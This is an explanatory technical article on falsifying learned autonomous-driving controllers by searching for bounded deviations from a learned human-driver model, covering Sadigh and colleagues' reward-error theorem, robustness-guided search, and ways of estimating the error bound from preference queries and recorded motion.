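# Falsification of Learned Controllers: Searching for Human Behaviours That Make Them Fail

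## What falsification asks of a learned controller

Falsification is a method of finding faults in machines that act on their own. An engineer states precisely what the machine must never do, sets limits on the situations it may face, and has a computer search within those limits for a case in which the machine does it anyway. For example, a self-driving car may move into the next lane because its software predicts that the driver behind will make room. If that driver slows a little less than predicted, the cars may collide. Falsification here means searching for a departure from the prediction that is small enough to be believable but still causes a crash.

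*Verifying Robustness of Human-Aware Autonomous Cars* (Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia, 2019) centres on a manoeuvre of this kind. The car plans with a *human model*, a learned prediction of what a person will do. The model predicts that the other driver will protect her own safety and keep clear, so the car begins to move over. She may follow a slightly different path, which can be enough to cause a collision. The car's program is a *learned controller*, meaning that it chooses a robot's actions and either was itself trained on data or plans with a model that was. A *falsifying behaviour* is a human behaviour, within limits set by the engineer, that makes the controller fail.

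### How the car decides to move over

Engineers describe the scene at each moment by its *state*, which for two cars is each car's position, speed and heading. The car and the driver both take *actions*, such as steering and accelerating, and equations of motion give the next state from the current state and the two actions.

The car chooses among actions by scoring them with a formula called a *reward function*. It gives a high score to a course of action that completes the lane change, avoids the other car and follows the rules of the road. The driver also gets a reward function, on the assumption that she will do roughly what scores highest for her. In *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis with a chapter on the same falsification problem, Sadigh (2017) argues for modelling people this way rather than as moving obstacles, the older approach, because people respond to what a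 robot does. A car that edges towards the next lane may prompt an attentive driver to slow down and let it in, and a planner that treats her as an obstacle cannot make use of that.

Nobody can observe the driver's formula directly, so engineers infer it from examples of driving, using *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the machine learns behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. Sadigh and colleagues wrote the driver's reward at each time step as a weighted sum, r = w · φ, where φ is a list of five features: distance to the edges of the road, distance to the middle of the lane, heading, speed, and distance to other vehicles. The weights w represent how much the driver cares about each feature. The method assumes that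 the probability of a course of action is proportional to exp(R), where R is its total reward, so a course worth one point more is about 2.7 times as likely. The learned weights are those that make the demonstrated drives most probable.

The car uses its prediction of the driver to plan. Most of the cars in this literature plan with *model predictive control*, which Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) describe in *Safe Learning in Robotics* as a loop. At every time step, the controller finds the best sequence of actions for the near future, carries out only the first, and then solves the problem again from its new state. In the lane change, the car pairs each candidate plan with the response that would maximise the driver's own reward, and picks the plan that scores best given that response.

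Replanning corrects for some prediction errors. If a driver fails to slow in the first half second, the car's next plan starts from the resulting state. But the car still predicts her behaviour with the same formula, unless it also updates that formula as it drives, so it may go on expecting her to yield.

Other learned controllers have no explicit plan. In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2026) study neural networks that turn a stream of sensor readings into commands and are trained by trial and error or by imitating a human operator. Such training generally does not guarantee that the controller will always behave as its designers want. The search that Sadigh and colleagues propose applies to these controllers too, because it needs only the robot's actions.

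### Why the prediction is wrong, and why the error needs a limit

Sadigh and colleagues name two main causes of error in a human model: too little data and a wrong assumption in the learning method. More data does not fix the second. A person's real preferences may not be a weighted sum of any features, or the designers may have left out a feature that matters to her. For example, no weighting of the five features above describes a driver who is glancing at her phone.

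Differences between people add to both. The car learns from a collection of demonstrations and then meets one driver. Even a perfect model of the average driver would be wrong about her, and as Sadigh points out, she is more aggressive or more attentive on some occasions than on others.

Requiring the car to stay safe whatever the driver does would make falsification pointless. A driver who swerves into the car from a metre away will hit it however good the controller is, so the engineer learns nothing about the controller's quality from finding her. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough deviation can typically induce a failure. Experts who write human models by hand sometimes take this approach, treating whatever they are unsure of as the move of an adversary, and Sadigh and colleagues call the result extremely conservative.

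The *error bound* is an assumed limit on how far real behaviour departs from the human model. In the lane-change study, it is a number, δ, that caps the gap between the driver's true reward function and the learned one. The *violation threshold* is the smallest error bound at which a falsifying behaviour exists. A controller with a higher threshold is more robust, because people must depart further from the model's predictions before it can fail.

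A larger bound allows every behaviour that a smaller one does, so a behaviour that defeats the controller at a bound of 0.2, for example, also defeats it at 0.3. Finding that behaviour shows that the threshold is 0.2 or lower. If a search at 0.1 finds nothing, the threshold could still be 0.1 or lower, because the search may have missed a behaviour that defeats the controller.

Control engineers have long worked with limits of this sort. Robust control, as Brunke and colleagues explain, guarantees stability only against disturbances inside a bound that the designer fixes in advance. In both fields, the conclusion depends on how well the bound is chosen. A bound that is too tight leaves out things that real drivers do, while one that is too loose leads to rejecting controllers that would have been fine.

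### Three questions about the same car

Failure, like error, needs an exact definition. A *specification* states precisely what the system must do or avoid. "The cars never touch" is a safety property, which means it forbids a bad event, and a single recorded run in which the cars touch refutes it. "The car eventually completes the lane change" is harder to refute, because however long a run lasts, the car might still complete the change later. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that showing a violation of this second kind of property takes a formal argument. (A cyber-physical system is one in which software and physical machinery interact over time, such as a car, aircraft or robot.) Engineers can avoid this difficulty by adding a deadline, such as ten seconds, so that a finite run can show whether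 the car met it.

For a fixed controller, specification and error bound, B is the set of human behaviours that the bound allows, and f(x) is the run that results when the person behaves in way x. An engineer can ask three questions about the car.

| Method | Question | What a yes establishes | What a no establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Did any of the n runs violate the specification? | The controller can fail, and the engineer has the run that proves it | These n runs passed |
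| Falsification | Is there some x in B for which f(x) violates the specification? | A falsifying behaviour exists within the bound | No behaviour within the bound causes a violation |
| Formal verification | Does f(x) meet the specification for every x in B? | No behaviour within the bound causes a violation | A falsifying behaviour exists within the bound |

In *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan define formal verification as the question of whether all of a system's behaviours satisfy a property, and falsification as the question of whether some behaviour violates it. A single violating run answers both questions, but no number of satisfying runs can answer either when the set of possible behaviours is infinite, as it is for anything a steering wheel can do. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan therefore call a falsification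 search that finds no violation inconclusive. They add that many verification procedures have a similar limitation, because failure to find a proof does not mean that the system is unsafe.

The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, makes the same division, grouping falsification with methods that sample runs and treating formal methods separately. In their survey, Corso and colleagues define falsification as finding a disturbance that makes the system violate its specification. A disturbance is anything in the environment that the tester can vary, which in the lane change is the driver.

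Verification gives a stronger answer than falsification, but a proof has to account for every possible execution, which Corso and colleagues observe often scales badly to large problems. The usual approach computes all the states that a system could get into and checks that none is unsafe. Elimelech and colleagues describe this problem as undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm solves every case, and they consider the approach practical only for fairly simple systems or under special restrictions. It also needs a mathematical description of the system, and the proof holds for that description, which may not match the car on the road. Falsification needs only a simulator that it can run repeatedly.

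A falsifying behaviour shows that failure is possible within the bound, but not how often a real driver would behave that way. Brunke and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, which must always hold, from probabilistic ones, which must hold with at least a stated probability. A single falsifying behaviour refutes a hard constraint, but does not by itself refute a requirement that the car avoid collision in 99.99% of lane changes. Corso and colleagues therefore list two tasks besides falsification: finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. Both require a model of how probable each behaviour is, which an error bound does not supply.

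### What random runs miss

The simplest way to look for a falsifying behaviour is to draw human behaviours at random and simulate them one by one until one causes a crash. This works well when failures are common. But if only 1 behaviour in 10,000 causes a failure, the chance that 1,000 independent runs all miss it is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90.5%. The chance is still 37% after 10,000 runs, and reducing it to 5% takes about 30,000.

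The same arithmetic also bounds the failure rate when testing finds no failures. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n runs without a failure, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is approximately 0 to 3/n. A failure rate of 0.3%, thirty times the rate in the example, is therefore still plausible after a thousand runs without a failure.

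According to O'Reilly's *Case Summary* of a business statistics textbook, the rule requires independent trials with a constant probability of failure. Both conditions are easy to break in this setting. A thousand simulated drivers are not a thousand independent trials if they are all slight variations on the same twenty recordings. Retuning the controller halfway through can change the probability of failure, so the count of trials has to start again. The limit of 3/n also applies only to the mix of behaviours that the simulator draws, so it does not cover late braking if the simulator never produces a driver who brakes late.

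These numbers matter most late in development. Early faults tend to show up in ordinary simulation, but *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) points out that bugs which survive several rounds of testing take a lot of effort to find with more of the same testing. Elimelech and colleagues also report that falsification is often hardest when the controller is well trained.

### Searching with a direction

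Random sampling discards most of the information in each run. A run in which the cars miss each other by ten centimetres counts as a pass, just like one in which they miss by ten metres, but it is a better place to search next. Falsification tools keep this information as a *robustness value*, which is positive when a run meets the specification and negative when it violates it, and whose size gives the margin. For collision avoidance, the margin can be the smallest distance between the two vehicles. The search then minimises the robustness value to find a behaviour that drives it below zero.

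Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) give a small example in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*. A simulated car with an automatic transmission takes throttle and brake as inputs, and its speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. The robustness value is 120 minus the highest speed in that window. With full throttle at first and none later, the car peaks at 119.6 inside the window, for a value of about +0.4. It exceeds 120 shortly afterwards, outside the period the specification covers. With full throttle throughout, the car reaches 120.2 at the twentieth second, so the value is about −0.2 and the run is a counterexample. A pass-or-fail result would not have shown that the first run was close to failing.

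Directed search has two drawbacks. First, it concentrates on dangerous cases, so the share of its runs that fail is not an estimate of how often the system would fail in use. Second, it can miss failures. The robustness value depends on the worst moment of a run, and for more complicated specifications it nests minima inside maxima, so a small change in behaviour can shift which moment determines the value. This creates kinks and local minima, and the search can settle in one of them at a near miss while a collision lies elsewhere within the bound.

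## What theory proves about a bounded error in the human model

To search within an error bound, an engineer has to know which human behaviours the bound allows. Sadigh and colleagues place the bound on the driver's reward function, which suits a car that predicts people by their rewards. The allowed behaviours would be simple to identify if the bound applied to actions, for example by letting a driver brake up to 10% less than predicted. But a simulator takes steering and acceleration as inputs, and it is not obvious which manoeuvres a slightly different reward function could produce. Their main theorem reduces this question to a single inequality.

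### From a bound on rewards to a search over actions

Suppose that the car has chosen its plan for the next N time steps, and let u be a sequence of actions that the driver might take over those steps. R(u) is the total reward that the human model gives to u. R†(u) is the total under the driver's true reward function, which nobody knows. Both totals also depend on the starting state and the car's plan, which stay fixed for now. The error bound is

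|R(u) − R†(u)| < δ

for every u, every starting state and every plan. Sadigh and colleagues put no other restriction on R†.

The bound applies to the total error over the horizon. If N is 5 and the model is wrong by 0.03 in the same direction at every step, the errors add up to 0.15, which exceeds a bound of 0.10. The bound also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling a driver's true reward function does not change which actions she prefers, but it can push the model's error far past the bound. A δ of 0.10 therefore means little unless the reward scale is known, and the violation thresholds of two cars are comparable only if their human models use the same scale.

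The search is for the u that gives the car the lowest reward, provided u is the driver's best choice under some R† within the bound. That u produces the worst outcome for the car when the driver acts in her own interest and the car's estimate of that interest is off by less than δ.

Checking the condition directly would be very hard. For each u, a computer would have to look through all the functions within δ of R for one that makes u the best choice. There are infinitely many, and most of them have no short description. Sadigh and colleagues prove that the condition is equivalent to

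R(u) > R* − 2δ

where R* is the highest total that the human model gives to any sequence of actions, given the car's plan. The unknown function R† has disappeared.

### An example with three actions

The numbers in this example are invented. A car starts to change lanes, and the driver behind can yield, hold her speed or accelerate. Only accelerating causes a collision.

| Driver's action | Learned reward | Shortfall from the best | Allowed if δ is greater than | Collision |
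|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Hold speed | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.035 | No |
| Accelerate | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Yes |

Here R* is 1.00. If δ is 0.05, the driver's action must score more than 0.90, so she may yield or hold her speed, and the car is safe. If δ is 0.12, the cut-off falls to 0.76 and she may also accelerate. The violation threshold is 0.10. At that bound she still may not accelerate, because accelerating scores 0.80 and the score must exceed the cut-off, which is also 0.80. Any larger bound allows the collision.

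The same calculation works in general. The violation threshold is half the gap between R* and the highest learned reward of any behaviour that violates the specification.

### Proving the equivalence

Suppose that u is the driver's best choice under some true reward R† within the bound. Let u* be the sequence that the human model predicts, so that R(u*) = R*. Then

R(u) > R†(u) − δ ≥ R†(u*) − δ > R(u*) − 2δ = R* − 2δ.

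The two strict inequalities follow from the error bound. The middle inequality holds because the driver likes u at least as much as u*. The factor of two appears because the model can be wrong about both sequences. In the example, a driver who prefers accelerating to yielding must differ from the model by a total of at least 0.20 on the two actions, so the model must be wrong by at least 0.10 about at least one of them, regardless of its errors about other actions.

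To prove the converse, Sadigh and colleagues take a sequence u that satisfies the inequality and construct a reward function that would make a driver choose it. They add δ to the total for u and subtract δ from the total for every other sequence. The new total for u is above R* − δ, because R(u) was above R* − 2δ. Every other total is now at most R* − δ, because none was above R* before. So u is the best choice. In the example with δ = 0.12, the total for accelerating rises to 0.92, while the totals for yielding and holding speed fall to 0.88 and 0.81.

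This construction changes every total by exactly δ, but the bound requires a change of less than δ. A slightly smaller shift fixes this. Let g = R* − R(u) be the shortfall of u. By the inequality, g is less than 2δ, so we can choose a number s strictly between g/2 and δ. Add s to the total for u and subtract s from all the others. The total for u becomes R* − g + s, and every other total is at most R* − s. Since 2s is greater than g, u still has the highest total, and no total has changed by as much as δ. In the example, s can be 0.11, which gives totals of 0.91 for accelerating, 0.89 for yielding and 0.82 for holding speed. For other starting states and other plans, R† can equal R. The theorem therefore holds as Sadigh and colleagues state it.

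The factor of two had already appeared in game theory. In *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games*, Balcan and Braverman (2010) studied two-player games whose payoffs are known only approximately. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. Their proof shows that a pair of strategies is an equilibrium of some game with payoffs within ε of the original if and only if every action the players use earns within 2ε of the best available payoff in the original game. They allow changes of exactly ε, so the problem at the boundary does not arise.

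Sadigh and colleagues also note that it is enough to limit the error in the difference between any two totals to 2δ, which is a weaker assumption than limiting the error in each total. Adding 5 to all of a driver's true totals would break the original bound, but it would change neither her behaviour nor the differences between totals. The weaker assumption also fits the data better, because Sadigh and colleagues estimate δ by asking people which of two drives they prefer, which gives information about differences.

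### Why the search is now tractable

With the theorem, the search takes three steps. The computer first works out the car's plan. It then finds the driver's best response to it under the human model, which gives R*. Finally, it minimises the car's reward over all u that satisfy the inequality. A driver who controls steering and acceleration makes two choices per time step, so the last step is a search over 2N numbers with one constraint. Standard optimisation software handles such problems, and in the car simulations it took about a quarter of a second on average.

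Finding a plan that withstands the worst allowed response is much harder. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) studies games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it and responds, much as the driver responds to the car. The follower may choose any action whose payoff is less than δ below the best one, and the leader prepares for the one that is worst for her. This is the same kind of condition as R(u) > R* − 2δ. If the strategy is fixed and the possible responses are few, the leader can find the worst one by checking each of them. But Gan and colleagues prove that choosing the best strategy under this rule is NP-hard, even approximately, so computer scientists do not expect any fast algorithm to solve every case. The running time of their exact method grows exponentially with the number of actions the follower has.

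They also show that two obvious alternatives to a robust strategy can do badly. They construct a game, with payoffs from 0 to 1, in which a leader who assumes a perfect response gets at least 0.25 less than a robust strategy would guarantee. A leader who prepares for every possible response also falls short by at least 0.25. So a car that plans for the predicted driver can be fragile even when a more robust plan exists, and planning against an arbitrary adversary does not reliably fix this.

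Gan and colleagues find one favourable case. If the leader can always make a chosen response better for the follower than every alternative by some margin Δ, and δ is smaller than Δ, then robustness reduces her payoff by at most δ/Δ. Likewise, in the lane change, if signalling earlier widened the gap between yielding and accelerating in the driver's learned reward from 0.20 to 0.40, the violation threshold would double to 0.20.

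### Could anyone have the reward that the proof constructs?

The proof needs some reward function that makes u the best choice. It uses a strange one, which raises the score of one exact sequence of actions and lowers the score of every other, including sequences that a passenger could not tell apart from it. A driver with this reward would strongly prefer turning the wheel by 3.00 degrees at a certain moment to turning it by 3.01.

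A smoother, less eccentric function also works. It gives every sequence that scores within g of the best the same total, R* − g/2, and adds g/2 to the total of every other sequence. No total changes by more than g/2, which is less than δ, and u ties for the highest total. This function describes a driver who does not care which of several good options she takes. In the example, however, all three actions would score 0.90, so she would also be indifferent between yielding and crashing.

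If the true reward must have a particular form, there may be no suitable function. Suppose the driver's reward is her speed multiplied by a single weight. A positive weight makes the fastest action best and a negative weight makes the slowest best, so no weight makes a middling speed the single best choice. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) studies a similar restriction in a different setting, where an attacker alters a learning algorithm's rewards to make it adopt a chosen behaviour. This is not always possible when the rewards must be linear in a given set of features. The attack works if the largest margin by which the target behaviour can beat the alternatives is positive, and the attacker finds that margin by solving an optimisation problem.

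If the search finds a falsifying behaviour, the theorem guarantees only that some reward function within δ of the learned one would lead to it. Perhaps no person has that reward, so an engineer still has to ask whether anyone would drive that way. If an exhaustive search shows that no sequence satisfying the inequality causes a violation, the result covers every driver whose true reward is within the bound, realistic or not, because the chain of inequalities holds for all such rewards.

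A negative result depends on the driver choosing the best action under her true reward. If she settles for an action up to κ worse, the same chain gives R(u) > R* − 2δ − κ, and the search has to cover that larger set. This matters because the learning method itself assumes that she chooses at random, with probability proportional to exp(R). Under that assumption, the scores in the example give yielding a probability of 36%, holding speed 34% and accelerating 30%. The human model would then predict a collision in almost a third of cases even with no error in the reward. The car's planning ignores this possibility because it considers only her best response.

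The assumption that probability rises with the learned reward R(u) also gives one way to judge whether a failure is plausible. Corso and colleagues list finding the most likely failure as a separate task, which requires a probability model. Under this assumption, the learned reward supplies that model, and the most likely failure is the violating behaviour with the highest learned reward. The same behaviour sets the violation threshold, so an engineer who finds the threshold has also found the most likely failure according to the human model, though the model may be wrong about which failures are likely.

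Another option is to bound behaviour directly. *Counter-example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior* (2020) uses recorded human driving and simulated failures to learn a range that should contain people's reactions. Its probabilistic guarantee depends on the amount of data. Such a range stays closer to observed driving, but it does not explain drivers' behaviour by any goal. A third option, used in studies of simulated workers and patients, is to limit how far a simulated person's policy may diverge from a reference policy.

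### What changes when the car replans

The theorem holds the car's plan fixed for the whole horizon, as the planner does when it predicts the driver's response. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) describes this as turn-taking, in which the robot plans first and the person takes that plan as given when she responds. Sadigh adopted this approach partly because a full game of mutual influence is intractable with continuous actions, and partly because people tend not to play Nash equilibria in everyday tasks. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) defends the approximation on the grounds that the car replans constantly.

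Replanning may justify the approximation for driving, but it can lead falsification to find collisions that would not happen. The search assumes that the car carries out all N steps of its plan, whereas a car that replans does not. In the example, the car might detect within a fraction of a second that the driver is accelerating and steer back into its own lane, avoiding the collision that the search found. Engineers can check for this by replaying the driver's actions in a simulator with replanning switched on.

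The opposite mistake is harder to notice. Suppose holding speed is harmless during one plan, and the human model again scores it 0.07 below yielding when the car next plans. If holding speed a second time brings the cars too close to avoid each other, a collision is possible as soon as δ exceeds 0.035. A search over a single horizon would still report a threshold of 0.10. A short horizon can also end before a collision that is already unavoidable.

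An engineer could instead simulate the whole encounter and apply the inequality each time the car replans, with a new R* for the new state and plan. This covers any driver whose reward stays within the bound, provided that the driver also replans at each step. It also allows drivers whose true reward changes from one moment to the next, so some of the failures it finds may require a person with no consistent preferences. The search takes more computation, because changing the driver's early actions alters the car's later plans, which the computer then has to recalculate.

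Some cars also revise their human model as they drive. *Deception Game* (2023) handles this by including the robot's beliefs about the person in the system state. The analysis can then account for how the person's actions would change those beliefs, and whether misleading early actions could leave the robot unable to avoid a collision later. In a small simulated driving problem with five state variables, the resulting controller kept every trial safe when the human behaved as modelled, and it performed nearly as well as an optimistic controller that was not safe. The calculation used a grid over all five variables, and such grids grow very quickly as variables are added.

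With several people, even the fixed-plan version is difficult, because each person's best action depends on what the others do. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* avoids this problem by having each car consider its influence on one driver and treat everyone else's actions as fixed. In *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026) study the harder case, where a leader prepares for the worst approximate equilibrium among several followers. They describe the theory as largely open for general models with continuous time and randomness, and part of their solution is heuristic. They also study a related two-player game in which the players' controls do not react to each other's moves. The value of this game generally differs from the value given by the standard equation for games with feedback, which is another reason not to assume that a result for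 a fixed plan carries over to a car that replans.

### Low rewards, violations and missed solutions

Sadigh and colleagues minimise the car's reward rather than search for a violation of the specification. The minimisation always returns some behaviour, even if it causes no violation. In the example with δ = 0.05, it might return holding speed, because the car scores badly for ending up close to the other vehicle. The cars never touch, so holding speed does not falsify the controller. In their simulations, a reward below zero corresponded to a collision, but that depends on how they wrote the reward function.

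Published reward functions often rank outcomes in ways that their designers presumably did not intend. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on training self-driving cars by reinforcement learning. They could compare crashing halfway to the destination with staying parked under nine of the reward functions, and seven of those scored the crash higher. A search that minimised one of those seven rewards could report a parked car as the worst outcome and miss a collision. Thirteen of the 19 publications also rewarded driving habits, such as staying near the centre of the lane. These rewards fall whenever the car breaks the habit, even to avoid an accident.

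The remedy is to minimise the specification's robustness value instead. The theorem still applies because it concerns which human behaviours the bound allows, not what the search minimises. *Learning to falsify automated driving vehicles with prior knowledge* (2021) does this by training an adversary with reinforcement learning. The adversary's reward is based on the robustness value and is high when the car violates its specification. In a later chapter of the thesis, Sadigh also finds counterexamples by minimising a robustness value, though for a different kind of controller.

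Whichever quantity the search minimises, the solver may stop at a local optimum, where no small change to the human's behaviour makes the outcome worse for the car but a very different behaviour would. The reported violation threshold is then too high. A larger bound only adds behaviours, so the car's worst reward under a fixed plan can never rise with δ, and Gan and colleagues prove the same for their leader's guaranteed payoff. If a solver finds a worse outcome at δ = 0.03 than at 0.04, it has therefore missed the true minimum at 0.04. Sadigh and colleagues suspect that local optima caused the bumps in one of their curves. Starting each search from the solution for the next smaller bound would prevent such rises, but it would not guarantee the true minimum.

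Falsification tools for complete simulators usually treat the task as global optimisation. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) lists genetic algorithms, tree search and reinforcement learning among the methods in use. These methods search more widely than a solver that follows local gradients, but they too can miss the worst behaviour.

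R* can also be wrong, because it comes from an optimisation, and an error there has the opposite effect. If the solver missed yielding and returned holding speed as the driver's best response, R* would be 0.93 instead of 1.00. Accelerating would then appear to fall only 0.13 short, and the reported threshold would be 0.065 instead of 0.10. Some of the failures found would lie outside the real bound, but any behaviour the search still ruled out would be correctly ruled out, because an R* that is too low only enlarges the allowed set.

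## How questions to people measure the error of the model

The search needs a value for δ, which Sadigh and colleagues estimate by asking people which of two drives they prefer. Each answer shows whether the difference between two of the model's errors is above or below a known number. Many answers give a rough estimate of the errors' size.

### What one answer reveals

Call the two drives A and B. The human model gives them learned rewards R(A) and R(B). The error Δ is the true reward minus the learned reward, so the true reward of A is R(A) + Δ(A). If a person prefers A, then

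R(A) + Δ(A) > R(B) + Δ(B).

Rearranging gives χ > c, where χ = Δ(A) − Δ(B) and c = R(B) − R(A). If she prefers B, then χ < c. The engineer knows c in advance because it depends only on the learned rewards.

In the earlier lane-change example, let A be the drive in which she holds her speed, with a learned reward of 0.93, and B the drive in which she yields, with a learned reward of 1.00, so that c is 0.07. If she chooses A, the model is wrong about the difference in reward between the two drives by more than 0.07. If she chooses B, as the model predicts, we learn only that χ is below 0.07, possibly far below.

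The theorem needs only a limit of 2δ on the size of χ.

### From answers to a probability curve

The method next estimates, for each c, the probability that χ is less than c. It sorts the M answers in increasing order of c and marks each one + if χ > c and − if χ < c. Let pᵢ be the probability that χ is below the i-th value of c. The pᵢ never decrease along the list, because if χ is below one value of c, it is also below every larger value.

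If the answers are independent, the probability of getting exactly these answers is the product of one factor per answer, 1 − pᵢ for a plus and pᵢ for a minus. The maximum likelihood estimate is the rising sequence of probabilities that maximizes this product. Here is an example with six invented answers.

| c | Answer | Best p if order did not matter | Best rising p |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | + | 0 | 0 |
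| −0.05 | + | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | − | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.06 | + | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.10 | − | 1 | 1 |
| 0.20 | − | 1 | 1 |

Without the ordering rule, every plus would get probability 0 and every minus would get 1. The probability would then fall from 1 to 0 between the third answer and the fourth, which the rule forbids. The best fix is to give those two answers the same probability, q. Together they contribute q(1 − q) to the product, which is largest when q is 0.5.

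In general, when several neighbouring answers share a value, the best value is the fraction of them that are minuses. Sadigh and colleagues choose which answers to group by drawing a path on a grid. The path starts at the origin and moves one square right for each plus and one up for each minus. In the example it runs from (0, 0) to (2, 0), up to (2, 1), right to (3, 1) and up to (3, 3).

The convex hull of the path is the smallest convex shape that contains it. Its lower edge here has three straight pieces, which run from (0, 0) to (2, 0), then to (3, 1), then to (3, 3). Each piece represents one group of answers, and the group's probability is the fraction of its steps that go upward. This gives 0/2, 1/2 and 2/2, as in the table. Sadigh and colleagues prove that the hull always gives the maximum likelihood estimate. Sorting takes time proportional to M log M and the hull takes time proportional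 to M, so a computer could easily handle thousands of answers.

To get δ from the curve, the engineer picks a tolerated error ε and chooses 2δ so that the size of χ exceeds it with probability less than ε. In the example curve, all the probability lies between −0.05 and 0.10, so 2δ is 0.10 and δ is 0.05. In the lane-change example, this value of δ allows the driver to hold her speed but not to accelerate.

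Six answers are too few to justify that much certainty. The curve reaches 1 at c = 0.10 because both answers at or above that value happened to be minuses, and two questions could easily have missed a larger error. Sadigh and colleagues also suggest fitting a normal distribution, which never rules out large errors completely. But its estimate of how common large errors are depends heavily on the assumed bell shape, because few of the answers provide evidence about them.

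### One hundred comparisons

Sadigh and colleagues collected 100 comparisons and settled on δ = 0.1. They attribute the answers to "the human" and do not say whether this was one driver or several. If it was one, the result does not cover differences between people.

The confidence attached to this δ is unclear. They write that they chose 0.1 "for confidence level of ε = 0.74", but they had defined ε as the tolerated error and 1 − ε as the confidence level. If ε is 0.74, χ could exceed 0.2 in up to 74% of comparisons. They probably meant that the confidence level was 74%, which would still allow χ to exceed 0.2 in up to 26% of comparisons. Sadigh uses the same wording in the thesis, so it does not settle which they meant.

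Either way, a somewhat stricter confidence level could have reversed the conclusion about the controller by pushing δ past 0.11, the violation threshold found for the lane change. The chosen δ is only just below that threshold.

### How far the assumptions hold

The method treats the errors on the two drives as independent draws from one distribution. But similar drives probably have similar errors. If the model overrates one late braking manoeuvre, it will overrate another that starts a tenth of a second later. These shared errors cancel in the difference. With a correlation of 0.9 between the two errors, χ is typically less than a third as large as it would be if they were unrelated. An experimenter who mostly shows people similar drives will therefore get a δ that is too small for the search, which may compare yielding with a crash.

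Sadigh and colleagues also assume that the errors are symmetric, meaning that the model is as likely to overrate a drive by a given amount as to underrate it by that amount. They need this assumption to recover the distribution of a single error, because a lopsided distribution and its mirror image would produce the same answers. The search uses only the distribution of χ, so it does not need to recover the distribution of a single error. If the two errors are independent draws from the same distribution, χ is symmetric even when the individual errors are not.

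The estimated curve can be asymmetric, however, and it depends on which drive the experimenter calls A. Swapping the names in the fourth invented answer turns a plus at 0.06 into a minus at −0.06. The curve then allows values of χ down to −0.15, and δ rises from 0.05 to 0.075, even though no one's judgement has changed. A simple correction is to enter every answer twice, once under each naming, which brings δ back to 0.05 in the example.

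A third assumption is that people answer consistently. In the thesis, Sadigh describes them as "not noisy". This conflicts with the human model, which is based on the exp(R) rule for random choice. A person who answered questions by that rule would prefer holding speed to yielding 48% of the time, even if the learned rewards were exactly right. Each of those answers would count in the estimate as a model error of more than 0.07. Noise of this kind tends to make δ too large, so the search includes behaviour that it should have excluded.

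The method uses what people say they prefer in place of what they do. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that the two can differ, but consider stated preference a reasonable estimate for falsification. The difference could make the estimate of δ too high or too low. For example, someone watching two animations may choose the courteous drive, but refuse to let anyone in when she is late for work. Her answers would make a model that predicts courtesy look more accurate than it is.

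### Most pairs are not all pairs

The theorem requires a limit that holds for every pair of drives, and the experiment would not provide one even if all these assumptions held. It estimates a quantile, which covers only a stated share of pairs like those in the experiment.

A quantile might be enough for a single pair chosen in advance, but the search looks through a huge number of behaviours for the one that is worst for the car. If each behaviour had an independent 26% chance of an error beyond the limit, the chance of at least one such error among ten behaviours would be 95%. Real errors are not independent, so the true figure will differ, but a limit that fails for a quarter of pairs will almost certainly fail somewhere in a large search.

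Drivers seldom demonstrate near-collisions, so the learned reward is probably least accurate for the behaviours the search is meant to find.

This gap is most serious when the search finds nothing, because that result applies only to drivers whose rewards stay within the limit on every pair. The experiment suggests that its respondent was not one of them.

Stated preferences are least informative when people compare a behaviour that the search finds with the predicted response. Almost everyone, including people who later crash, will say that they would rather yield than crash.

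### Limits from recorded movement

*Conformal prediction* sets an error limit from what people did rather than what they say they prefer, and it does not need a reward function. Suppose a robot predicts where a pedestrian will walk. The engineer takes n recorded walks not used to train the predictor, measures how far each walk departed from the predicted path, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. If the tolerated miss rate is α, the limit is the error at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

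Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) set out the proof in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*. It assumes that the recorded walks and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. With n recordings, the new error is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. For 19 recordings and a tolerated miss rate of 10%, the limit is the 18th smallest recorded error, and the new error stays within it with probability 18/20, or 90%.

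This argument doesn't depend on how people choose their paths or how good the predictor is, but a poor predictor gets a wide limit. High coverage takes a lot of data. A limit that covers 99.99% of cases needs at least 9,999 recordings, because with fewer the required rank is beyond the end of the list. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) sets the limit to infinity in that case.

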